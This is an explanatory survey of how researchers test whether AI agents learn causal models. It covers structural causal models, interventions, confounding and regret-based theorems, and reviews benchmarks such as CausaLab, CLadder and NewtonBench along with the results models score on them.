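# Testing AI agents' causal models in unfamiliar environments

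## Causal models, interventions and what it means for them to transfer

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, receives observations in return and uses them to choose what to do next. People who test such agents often want to know why an agent succeeds as well as how well it scores. It may have learned what causes what in its surroundings, or it may have picked up habits that happen to work there. In familiar surroundings, the two can look alike indefinitely. Testers can tell them apart by putting the agent in an unfamiliar system, letting it experiment, and then changing something. Habits tied to the old arrangement tend to fail after the change, while an agent that knows the causes can work out which of its expectations still hold.

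### Variables, graphs and structural causal models

A variable is any feature of a system that can take different values: whether a lamp is on, how hot a crystal is, how many keys a player holds. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. The graph shows which influences exist and nothing about their size or form, and for that one needs a structural causal model (SCM). As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, an SCM consists of background variables U that get their values from outside, the variables V under study, a probability distribution over U, and one function for each variable in V:

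$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

The function computes the variable's value from the values of its parents and some background noise. The arrow means assignment, so the line cannot be rearranged like an algebraic equation. Each function is a mechanism, a rule for how one part of the system responds to others.

Almost everything depends on one further assumption, autonomy, which means that each mechanism stays the same when another changes. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, illustrate it with a gene knockout, which a modeller represents by replacing the equation for that gene and leaving the others unchanged. If the knockout also disturbs other genes directly, this representation is wrong, and the modeller has to treat the experiment as several interventions.

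The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels. Association covers what you can infer about one variable from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention covers what happens to one variable when somebody sets another, such as what happens to a headache when a person takes an aspirin. Counterfactuals cover how a past case would have gone had something been different, such as whether the headache would have passed without the aspirin.

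The notation distinguishes observation from intervention. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to 1. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) consider this distinction central and count any model as causal if it treats actions differently from observations, whatever its formalism.

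### Two lamps

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on (1) half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. Both are on in 45% of observations, both are off in 45%, only X is on in 5%, and only Y is on in 5%.

In one model, a coin flip sets X, and Y matches X with probability 0.9. In the other, the coin flip sets Y, and X matches Y with probability 0.9. Both models produce exactly the percentages above, so no number of observations can distinguish them, but switching X on directly can. If X causes Y, Y will then be on with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, the probability that Y is on stays at 0.5. In twenty such trials, lamp Y would be lit about eighteen times under the first model and about ten times under the second.

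A hidden switch could also drive both lamps, with neither lamp affecting the other. If each lamp copies the switch with a probability of about 0.947, the observations are again the same. Setting X alone cannot distinguish this model from the one in which Y causes X, so somebody has to set Y as well.

| Model | Chance that Y is on, after seeing X on | Chance that Y is on, after switching X on | Chance that X is on, after switching Y on |
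|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden switch causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hidden switch is a confounder, an unobserved cause of both variables. In Lange and Kording's example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. Aptitude can explain both, and a larger sample of students would not remove the confounding.

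Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and almost all of these also have high blood pressure. Doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, but most of the patients who get it are resistant. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost all SCMs, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels undecided.

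### Hard and shift interventions

Switching a lamp on by hand is a hard intervention. It fixes the value of a variable and cuts the variable off from its usual causes. A shift intervention adds something to the value and leaves the causes in place. Heinze-Deml and colleagues write the ordinary mechanism of a variable as a weighted sum of its parents plus noise:

$$X_j \leftarrow \sum_k \beta_{j,k} X_k + \varepsilon_j$$

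A hard intervention replaces the whole right-hand side with a chosen value z, while a shift intervention adds z to the existing right-hand side.

Suppose the temperature of a crystal is 1 plus twice the radiation it receives, and the radiation is 3, so the temperature is 7. A hard intervention sets the temperature to a fixed value, such as 5, and changing the radiation then has no effect on it. A shift intervention that adds 4 raises the temperature to 11, and radiation still affects it as much as before.

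In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents experiment on simulated crystals using controls that apply shift interventions. When an agent requests the value v, only the constant term in the equation is replaced, so in the example above it requests 5 and reads 11. An agent that mistook this for a hard intervention would fit the wrong equation to good data. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) classes both kinds as local interventions, which apply a function to a variable's value without depending on any other variable. A constant function gives a hard intervention, and adding a fixed amount gives a shift.

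Even a clean intervention can mislead in a larger system. If X affects Y only through M, setting X changes Y even though the causal graph has no arrow from X to Y. To find out whether X is a parent of Y, the experimenter has to vary X while holding M fixed. An experimenter can also miss a real parent. If X affects Y both directly and through M, the two effects may cancel, so that setting X leaves Y unchanged.

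### Acting, observing and hidden state

An agent in a new system acts, sees how the environment responds, revises its expectations and acts again. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loop to four actions: observe some cases, run an experiment, check the remaining budget, and submit an answer naming the direct causes of an outcome and the size of each effect. Observing a case uses less of the budget than experimenting on one, so the agent has to decide what is worth testing. Lange and Kording point out that causal learning is much easier for someone who can intervene than for someone who can only watch, and that people do learn by intervening. They treat people's ability to form a causal model on the fly in a new situation as a separate ability, which they call causal induction.

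An agent usually sees only part of the state, which is everything that determines what happens next. The rest is hidden state, such as a lock behind a door or a counter that runs down unseen. In some versions of *CausaLab*, the hidden state is a disturbance that takes a new value after every intervention and affects several readings at once, so the agent has to separate its effects from those of the stable mechanism. An agent's world model is whatever it has learned that lets it predict how its environment responds to actions. If the predictions also hold under interventions, that world model is a causal model.

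Most tests divide the loop into a learning phase, in which the agent explores, and a test phase, in which the evaluator scores it. In *CausaLab*, the agent studies old measurement records and experiments on one crystal. It must then predict the resonance frequency of another crystal, which obeys the same equations but has different properties, so the agent can't succeed by copying a frequency it saw earlier.

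### Unfamiliar to whom?

An environment family is the set of environments that one generator, format or design team could produce. All the levels of one game engine form a family, as do all the crystals in *CausaLab*. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it is tested. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the agent's training data.

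These terms all describe an environment relative to an agent's training history. A crystal with newly sampled equations is unfamiliar to an agent that has never seen the format but routine for one that practised on ten thousand crystals from the same generator, even though neither has seen this particular crystal. Anyone who calls a test unfamiliar should therefore describe the agent's training history, but outsiders seldom have that information for commercial models.

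The rule that relates a cause to its effect should stay roughly the same when the environment changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the example of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature through physical processes, so the rule that yields temperature from altitude is roughly the same from place to place, even if one place is mountainous and the other flat.

The lamps show why direction matters. Suppose X causes Y, and the only change is that X is now on 90% of the time instead of half. An agent that predicts Y from X is still right 90% of the time. An agent that guesses X from Y does worse. When it sees Y off, it guesses that X is off. That guess used to be right 90% of the time but is now right 50% of the time, because X is on so often that half the cases where Y is off are failures to copy a lit X. The mechanism linking the lamps hasn't changed, but the accuracy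 of this guess also depends on how often X is on.

A causal model transfers in the sense that each of its parts can stay valid when others change. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* and the earlier *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) both describe an expectation, called sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. An agent that represents the mechanisms separately then has only a few to relearn. The expectation is about typical changes, and an evaluator can easily build a test that violates it.

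### Three things people call causal understanding

One ability is predicting the effects of interventions, such as saying that lamp Y will come on nine times in ten when someone switches lamp X on. Another is stating the mechanism, which here is that X causes Y and Y copies X with probability 0.9. A third is acting well after a change. If the agent's reward depends on Y being lit, and someone rewires the lamps so that Y does the opposite of X, the agent should start switching X off. A common measure of this third ability is regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible choice.

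An agent can make better predictions with a less accurate causal model. On six-variable systems in *CausaLab*, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the unseen frequency correctly in 92% of cases when it could only study existing records. The causal graphs it stated scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the graph has every correct arrow and no invented ones. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its graph score rose to 0.80.

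Acting well is also ambiguous evidence of a causal model. An agent with no model can recover from the rewiring by trial and error if it gets enough attempts, and Lange and Kording cite model-free reinforcement learning, which trains behaviour directly from reward, as proof that adaptive behaviour does not need an explicit internal model. However, Richens and Everitt prove that low regret across a sufficiently large set of shifts does require an approximate causal model. Whether low regret across only a handful of shifts requires one is an open question, so anyone reporting that an agent "understands" its environment should specify which of the three they measured.

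### Causal parrots

Language models are harder to test than a rat in a maze because they have read an enormous amount of text about causes. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Parrots* that one can learn that altitude lowers temperature either by inferring it from measurements or by reading it on Wikipedia. Text is full of experimental results, so a system trained only to predict text can learn answers to interventional questions without intervening on anything. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and reciting it reduced the training error.

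They do not prove this, and they say two of the three steps a proof would need are close to infeasible. Their own experiments had the problem they describe. GPT-4 answered all twenty of their questions about causal chains, and they could not rule out that it had trained on an earlier version of their paper.

The worry that language models only recite causal facts from their training text is easily overstated. A recited fact can still be a correct prediction about an intervention, and Zečević and colleagues accept that for a single question it makes no difference where the answer came from. Recitation fails in a system nobody has written about, because the model has no facts about it to recite.

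One check is to keep the problem and remove the familiar words. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) took questions from CLadder, a generator of yes-or-no causal puzzles (Jin et al., 2023), and replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2, leaving the graph and probabilities unchanged. On interventional questions, the accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger open-weight models lost 6.7 points on average. The loss was greatest on questions of the form "does X cause Y", and for the small models it disappeared where the original names were already nonsense words. This pattern fits recitation well. But accuracy had little room to fall, since guessing scores 50%, and the models had to answer without reasoning first, so the result is weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

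Those models score above 90% on CLadder, including on questions generated after their training. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score reflects causal reasoning. They deleted the causal graph and background conditions, which formal causal reasoning needs, from each question, and the scores of five frontier models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points. They then deleted numbers needed to calculate the answer, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using surface features of the text. Many questions about average effects could be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the wording was "increase" or "decrease".

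Deleting the graph gives weaker evidence than deleting the numbers, since a competent reader might guess the missing graph from the story. It is harder to explain how a model could legitimately score above chance without the numbers. Clarke and colleagues also report that frontier models fell to chance on CounterBench, a similar set from another source, where the random forest trained on CLadder still scored 79%. This strange pattern may reflect something about CounterBench as well as the models. Either way, Clarke and colleagues' main point holds. Fresh questions protect against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned patterns in the generator's output.

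A static question set, a list of written problems with the evidence included, cannot show whether an agent can learn causes for itself. *CausaLab* draws a new SCM for every episode, and *Causal Discovery Bench* gives its variables random strings for names, so that no remembered fact applies. Both also make the agent collect its own evidence, which is where much of the difficulty lies. When Liu and colleagues gave a mid-tier model enough data from properly controlled experiments, it identified the right causal structure in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free to move, it identified the right structure in 9. When agents had to design the experiments themselves, in systems with linear equations, 94.4% of the traceable errors came from the experimental design rather than the reasoning afterwards.

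## What behaviour can prove about an agent's causal model

An evaluator usually has only an agent's choices as evidence that it has a causal model. Richens and Everitt proved that low regret across a large enough set of shifts requires an approximate causal model, so choices can in principle prove that an agent has one. No practical test covers a set that large, so evaluators also need to know what a test on a smaller set can establish.

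### Low regret under every shift

In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent makes a single decision. It may observe some variables first, and its reward depends on the decision and on variables that may be hidden from it. In one example, a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller. The benefit depends on which of two diseases the patient has, and the doctor can't observe the disease directly. The evaluator knows the list of variables and the rule for the reward, and wants to recover the causal graph and the probabilities.

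The evaluator can apply any local intervention to any environment variable, hide some of the agent's inputs, or use a mixture, which picks between several interventions at random with fixed probabilities. Each of these counts as a shift. The evaluator tells the agent which shift it faces, and the agent has to choose without practising under it.

The theorems hold under two conditions. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward. Weather forecasting meets this condition, but chess doesn't, because each move changes the board. The second is that no single decision is best in every environment. Otherwise, an agent could always make that decision and have zero regret without knowing anything about the environment.

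Given these conditions, the choices of an agent with zero regret under every shift determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the reward, including variables the agent never observes. Exceptions require a numerical coincidence. For example, if X changes only how much Y varies, and the best decision depends only on Y's average, then the agent's choices can't reveal anything about X.

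Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent that loses at most δ in expected reward under each shift. Its choices determine each probability to within an error γ(δ):

$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here P is the true probability of a variable's value given its parents, and P′ is the recovered probability. The error bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph can lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false arrows. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for any shift.

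### Reading a probability off a switching point

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the agent's causal model. The evaluator varies a mixture until the agent changes its decision, then calculates a probability from the point where it switched.

Suppose an agent guesses whether Y will be 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. With probability q, the evaluator sets X to 1, which makes Y equal 1 with an unknown probability p. Otherwise the evaluator sets Y to 0. The agent knows q but has to guess before it learns which of the two happened. Guessing 1 earns qp on average and guessing 0 earns 1 − qp, so an optimal agent switches from 0 to 1 when qp = 0.5:

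$$q_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

An agent that switches at q = 0.625 therefore reveals that p = 0.8.

If the agent may have regret of up to 0.05, it can switch slightly too early or too late. The two guesses must then differ in value by no more than 0.05 at the switch, so qp lies between 0.475 and 0.525. With q at 0.625, p lies between 0.76 and 0.84.

To find out whether X affects Y, the evaluator repeats the procedure with X set to 0. Suppose the new switching point suggests that Y is then 1 with probability 0.78, with a possible range of about 0.74 to 0.82. This range overlaps with the range for X = 1, so the evaluator can't tell whether there is an arrow from X to Y. The recovered graph can therefore omit weak effects.

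The mixture above works only if p is more than 0.5. If p is lower, the agent guesses 0 at every q, and the evaluator has to set Y to 1 instead of 0 in the remaining cases. The agent then switches its guess when q(1 − p) = 0.5.

The same bets can distinguish the two lamp models, even though no number of observations could. If lamp X causes lamp Y, switching X on gives Y a 0.9 chance of being lit, so the agent should change its guess when q reaches about 0.56. If Y causes X, Y is lit half the time after X is switched on, and guessing 0 remains best at every q below 1.

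In a larger system, the evaluator starts with the variables that affect the reward directly and works backwards. At each step, they fix every variable outside the chain leading to the reward, find the switching point, and use the probabilities already recovered to calculate the next one.

Richens and Everitt tried this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the procedure identified the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, while guessing would be right in half. The systems were tiny, and the evaluator could query the agent as often as necessary, but the method tolerated fairly large errors by the agent.

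### Agents that pursue new goals

Most agents act many times, and each action changes what they face next. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to such sequential problems in 2025. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues instead kept the environment the same and varied the goal.

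The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other. The world model to be recovered is the set of transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An agent has a failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

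Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often a jump from a ledge reaches the far side. The agent has to make ten jumps, returning to the ledge after each one. To succeed, it must either press a red button at the start and then get across at most k times, or press a blue button at the start and then get across more than k times. Its first action is a bet on whether it will get across more than k times. The evaluator repeats the task with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the value of k at which the agent switches from blue to red.

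If the true probability of success is 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes in ten jumps is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%, so an optimal agent changes its choice at k = 8. The recovery algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of jumps, which gives an estimate of 0.75. With a hundred jumps, the agent changes its choice at k = 80, and the estimate is 0.795.

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

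$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten jumps make a goal of depth 21, and a hundred jumps make one of depth 201. For a true probability of 0.8, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | Optimal agent | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 201 reveals as much as an optimal agent does at depth 21. Even agents that usually fail at long goals need accurate knowledge to succeed as often as they do. Very rare transitions are an exception, since an agent can meet the bound without knowing about them.

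Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case bound guaranteed nothing, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 to 0.032 at a depth of 100, and barely changed at greater depths. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.156. The remaining error presumably came from the agents themselves, so further queries could not remove it.

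These agents planned with an explicit learned model of the transitions, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover, from the agents' choices alone, a model that is known to be there. It doesn't show that an agent built without such a model would acquire one.

The result also depends on the agent having to look ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach in the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If jumping left is more likely to work than jumping right, it should jump left, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The agent that guessed Y also made only one decision, but the evaluator had mixed in an outcome with known odds and could measure the unknown probability against it.

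A model of transitions contains less causal information than a structural causal model (SCM). If the state has two variables, X and Y, the transition probabilities generally don't reveal whether X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can pursue any new goal without knowing this, but it must know it to adapt to arbitrary shifts in X and Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. An evaluator who varies only the goals therefore can't claim to have tested the full causal graph.

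### What a handful of shifts leaves open

Suppose the evaluator in the guessing game tries only q = 0.3 and q = 0.9, and the agent correctly guesses 0 and then 1. Those answers are optimal for any p from 0.56 to 1. An agent that had memorised these two cases would also give them.

Even perfect knowledge of ordinary conditions may not determine how an agent will respond to a new intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. For its usual patients, it knows exactly how each treatment affects blood pressure and the outcome, which averages 0.4 under treatment 0 and 0.6 under treatment 1. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

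Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both match everything the AI has seen. In one, treatment 1 is better for the new patients, by 0.8 to 0.2, while in the other, treatment 0 is better, by 0.8 to 0.4. An observer who has seen the AI work only with its usual patients can't tell which model it has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose for the new ones. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in advance. This condition is easier to meet when the intervention sets a value that was already common in training, so such an intervention is a less informative test.

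Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one can learn about an environment from an agent's success at a single goal. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them, so learning which policy is optimal gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues consider the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and use ordinary reward maximisation instead. But the small amount of information they find also shows why Richens and colleagues needed so many goals.

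Limited testing supports a weaker claim. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case limit on regret with a limit on average regret over a stated set of tests, and allows the agent to act partly at random. It reduces each test to a bet between two outcomes. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, an agent that loses no more than 5% of the best possible success rate can bet on the less likely outcome with a probability of at most about 7%. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, that probability can be as high as 65%. Low average regret therefore shows that the agent makes the distinctions that matter on those tests, but it proves very little about whether the agent can tell which of two almost equally likely outcomes is more likely.

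Nayebi also shows that the recovered probabilities can be used to answer questions about interventions but generally not about counterfactuals, even if they are exactly right. His theorems do not imply that an agent makes distinctions that no test depends on. An evaluator who has tried twelve shifts should therefore name those twelve in the claim. To claim that the agent understands the environment, the evaluator also needs to argue that the twelve shifts are representative.

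### Unannounced shifts and relearning

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but their theorem also applies to tests where the change comes as a surprise. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it must have any knowledge that coping with announced shifts requires.

An agent that isn't told about the shift must also work out what has changed. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that sees only its own history. Suppose it reaches the same junction in two environments, and has to turn left in one and right in the other. It can't do well in both unless its memory on arrival tends to differ between them. Assume that a good agent always reaches the junction, that a wrong turn reduces its reward by 0.5, and that the agent loses at most 0.05 overall. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, their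 bound gives a difference of at least 0.8 between the two distributions of memory states, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

However, a single remembered bit, such as "the turns are swapped", would be enough to meet this requirement. Yamin and colleagues say explicitly that separate memories don't imply a model of the dynamics. Their second theorem shows that one can approximately decode the local dynamics from the memory if it contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a range of extra goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next step. An agent could be designed to work this way. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the planner treats shifts as interventions on a causal model and keeps a joint belief about which state it is in and which shift has occurred.

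Letting an agent relearn after a change weakens the conclusion that it already had a causal model much more than surprising it with the change does. In the painkiller example, Richens and Everitt let the doctor find a good policy for each changed population by trying treatments at random and seeing what happens. An observer could still use the resulting policies to work out how the two diseases are related. But the doctor didn't have to know this beforehand, because the information came from the patients treated after each change. To show that an agent already had a causal model, an evaluator has to look at the choices it makes before it gets feedback from the changed environment.

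The speed of relearning might still be evidence about an agent's causal model. When lamp X causes lamp Y and only the frequency of X changes, an agent that represents the system as "how often X is on, and how Y responds" has one number to update. An agent that represents it as "how often Y is on, and how X goes with it" has to update all three of its numbers. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2020) finds that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause. An evaluator can't rely on this result after other kinds of change. Fast relearning could also come from a better learning algorithm.

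### What has to stay the same

The theorems so far work backwards from good choices to a causal model. Transportability theory, which Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed, works in the other direction. As Richens and Everitt describe it, the theory determines whether partial knowledge of the causal graphs and data in an old and a new setting is enough to calculate the expected reward of a decision in the new setting.

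Suppose an agent has found by experiment that pulling a lever opens a gate 90% of the time in dry weather and 30% of the time in wet weather. Where it learned this, 80% of days were dry, so the lever worked 78% of the time overall. It then moves to a place where only 20% of days are dry. It can calculate the new success rate without touching the lever, by combining the old responses with the new weather:

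$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The stars mark the new place, x is pulling the lever, y is the gate opening, and z is the weather. The probability that pulling the lever opens the gate in the new place is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 42%. An agent that remembered only the overall figure of 78% would be badly wrong.

The calculation assumes that, in each kind of weather, the gate still responds to the lever as it did before. The frequency of wet days can change, as long as the agent can find out the new frequency. The habits of whoever used to pull the lever can change too, since the agent now pulls it. But if somebody has replaced the gate's motor, weather records don't help, and the agent has to pull the lever again. What it knows about the weather is still valid, so it only needs to relearn how the gate responds to the lever.

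Richens and Everitt argue that transportability theory can't establish by itself that agents need causal models to transfer what they know. The theory assumes that all of an agent's prior assumptions are constraints on a causal graph, so using it to prove that agents must learn causal models would be circular. Neural networks also exploit other kinds of regularities, which may be good enough for many tasks. Richens and Everitt's own theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works, but it requires the agent to have low regret under a vast range of shifts.

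The theorem limits what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to predict a label from a feature using only observed pairs of the two. To keep its regret low when either the feature or the label shifts, it would have to learn which one causes the other, but the pairs generally don't contain that information. It also needs data from interventions or a further assumption that is true.

### Is the model in the agent?

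Economists and philosophers have long inferred beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage's representation theorem states that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised expected utility according to some set of beliefs. Those beliefs summarise the agent's preferences and needn't be true. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

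Richens and colleagues argue that their own result is different because it measures success in the real environment. In the guessing game, an agent that switches at q = 0.5 behaves as if p were 1. If p is really 0.8, guessing 1 there earns 0.4 and guessing 0 earns 0.6, so the agent's regret is 0.2. From the switching point alone, an evaluator can tell only what the agent acts as if it believed. An evaluator who also knows that the agent's regret is low can infer the true value of p. They add that the same algorithm would recover the agent's subjective model, provided the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs.

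This answers the worry about arbitrary beliefs well, but it doesn't show how the agent produces its choices. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, which the agent might not use for planning. A table listing the best action for every possible question would also encode the model, although nothing in it would look like a causal graph.

Researchers have to examine the agent's internal states to learn what happens inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and turned out to represent the state of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the representation, and choices alone can't provide such evidence.

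Richens and colleagues object that such experiments risk circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited representation amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This seems too strong, since a researcher can edit the representation and observe whether the behaviour changes as predicted, without first assuming that it will. Their other complaints are more convincing. Researchers often need labelled examples to find the representation, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the tool that reads it, and outsiders can't access many agents' internal states.

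Behavioural tests can also miss a causal model that an agent has. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still plan badly. Its regret is then high and the theorems imply nothing about what it knows, so high regret is poor evidence that an agent lacks a causal model.

If an agent passes, the best argument that it isn't just looking up answers in a table is how large the table would have to be. There are four local interventions on a binary variable: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or flip it. Twenty such variables allow more than a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. An agent with far less memory than that must be calculating its answers from something more compact, though the theorems don't establish what that is. This argument doesn't work for a test with only twelve shifts, because a table with twelve rows would be enough to pass it.

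## Building a system the agent has not met before

An agent that already knows how a system works can pass a test of causal learning without learning anything. To make recall harder, an evaluator can sample the system's mechanisms at random, alter the laws of a familiar domain, or design a new world by hand. Each method has its own drawbacks.

### Sampling mechanisms at random

A generator samples a causal graph, then an equation for each variable, and gives the variables meaningless names. *CausaLab* generates its crystals' equations this way. Six variables allow about 3.8 million causal graphs without loops, and the coefficients can vary within each graph. Once the generator exists, producing more systems takes almost no effort, and the evaluator knows the exact right answer for each one.

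Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object in *NewtonBench* that such equations correspond to nothing in the real world. This matters little for testing whether an agent can learn causes at all, but it matters a lot for testing whether the agent would make a good physicist, because much of what a physicist knows, such as which quantities nature conserves, is useless in a random system.

Random sampling also produces unusable systems, in which an effect is too weak to detect or an output hardly varies, and the generator has to discard them. The systems it keeps will still share patterns, such as frequent use of linear equations, which an agent can learn in training.

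### Altering familiar laws

The alternative is to keep a domain that people care about and change its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared eleven familiar tasks with altered versions that call for the same kind of reasoning. They told the model the new rule each time. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did much worse on the altered versions:

| Task | Alteration | Familiar version | Altered version |
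|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program prints | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (guessing scores 50%) | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is inverted | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4 generally understood the new rules. When Wu and colleagues asked which number follows another in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. It added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on base-9 addition to 88%. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some general skill, mixed with procedures that worked only for the familiar versions.

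They also point out two weaknesses of the method. An altered task may be harder than the original, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. The alteration may also be too easy to undo. If it only replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model can swap the word back and use a memorised answer.

In NewtonBench, the agent has to discover the altered rule by experiment. Zheng and colleagues start from 12 laws, including gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for the bending of light. They write each law as a tree of operations and numbers, then change parts of the tree. For example, an exponent of 2 might become 1.5, or an addition might become a multiplication. These changes make the units inconsistent, so the researchers adjust the units of a physical constant. One or two changes give an easy law, one or two more give a medium one, and another one or two give a hard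 one.

This produced 108 altered laws. Each appears in three settings, on its own, in a simple system and in a complex system, which makes 324 tasks. When the law appears on its own, the agent sets the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and reads off the force. In the simple and complex systems, it may see only how a body moves and have to work back to the force using other equations given in the prompt. An answer counts as correct if the equation has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

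Newer scores come from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, who tested three lightweight models. The table gives the percentage of laws that each model found with a basic harness:

| Model | Tested by | All tasks | Easy law on its own | Hard law in a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Zheng and colleagues | 5.3 | 20.1 | 0.7 |
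| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 65.0 | 98.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | Zheng and colleagues | 72.9 | 92.4 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yu and colleagues | 37.7 | 78.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yu and colleagues | 46.6 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Yu and colleagues | 66.5 | 94.4 | 12.5 |

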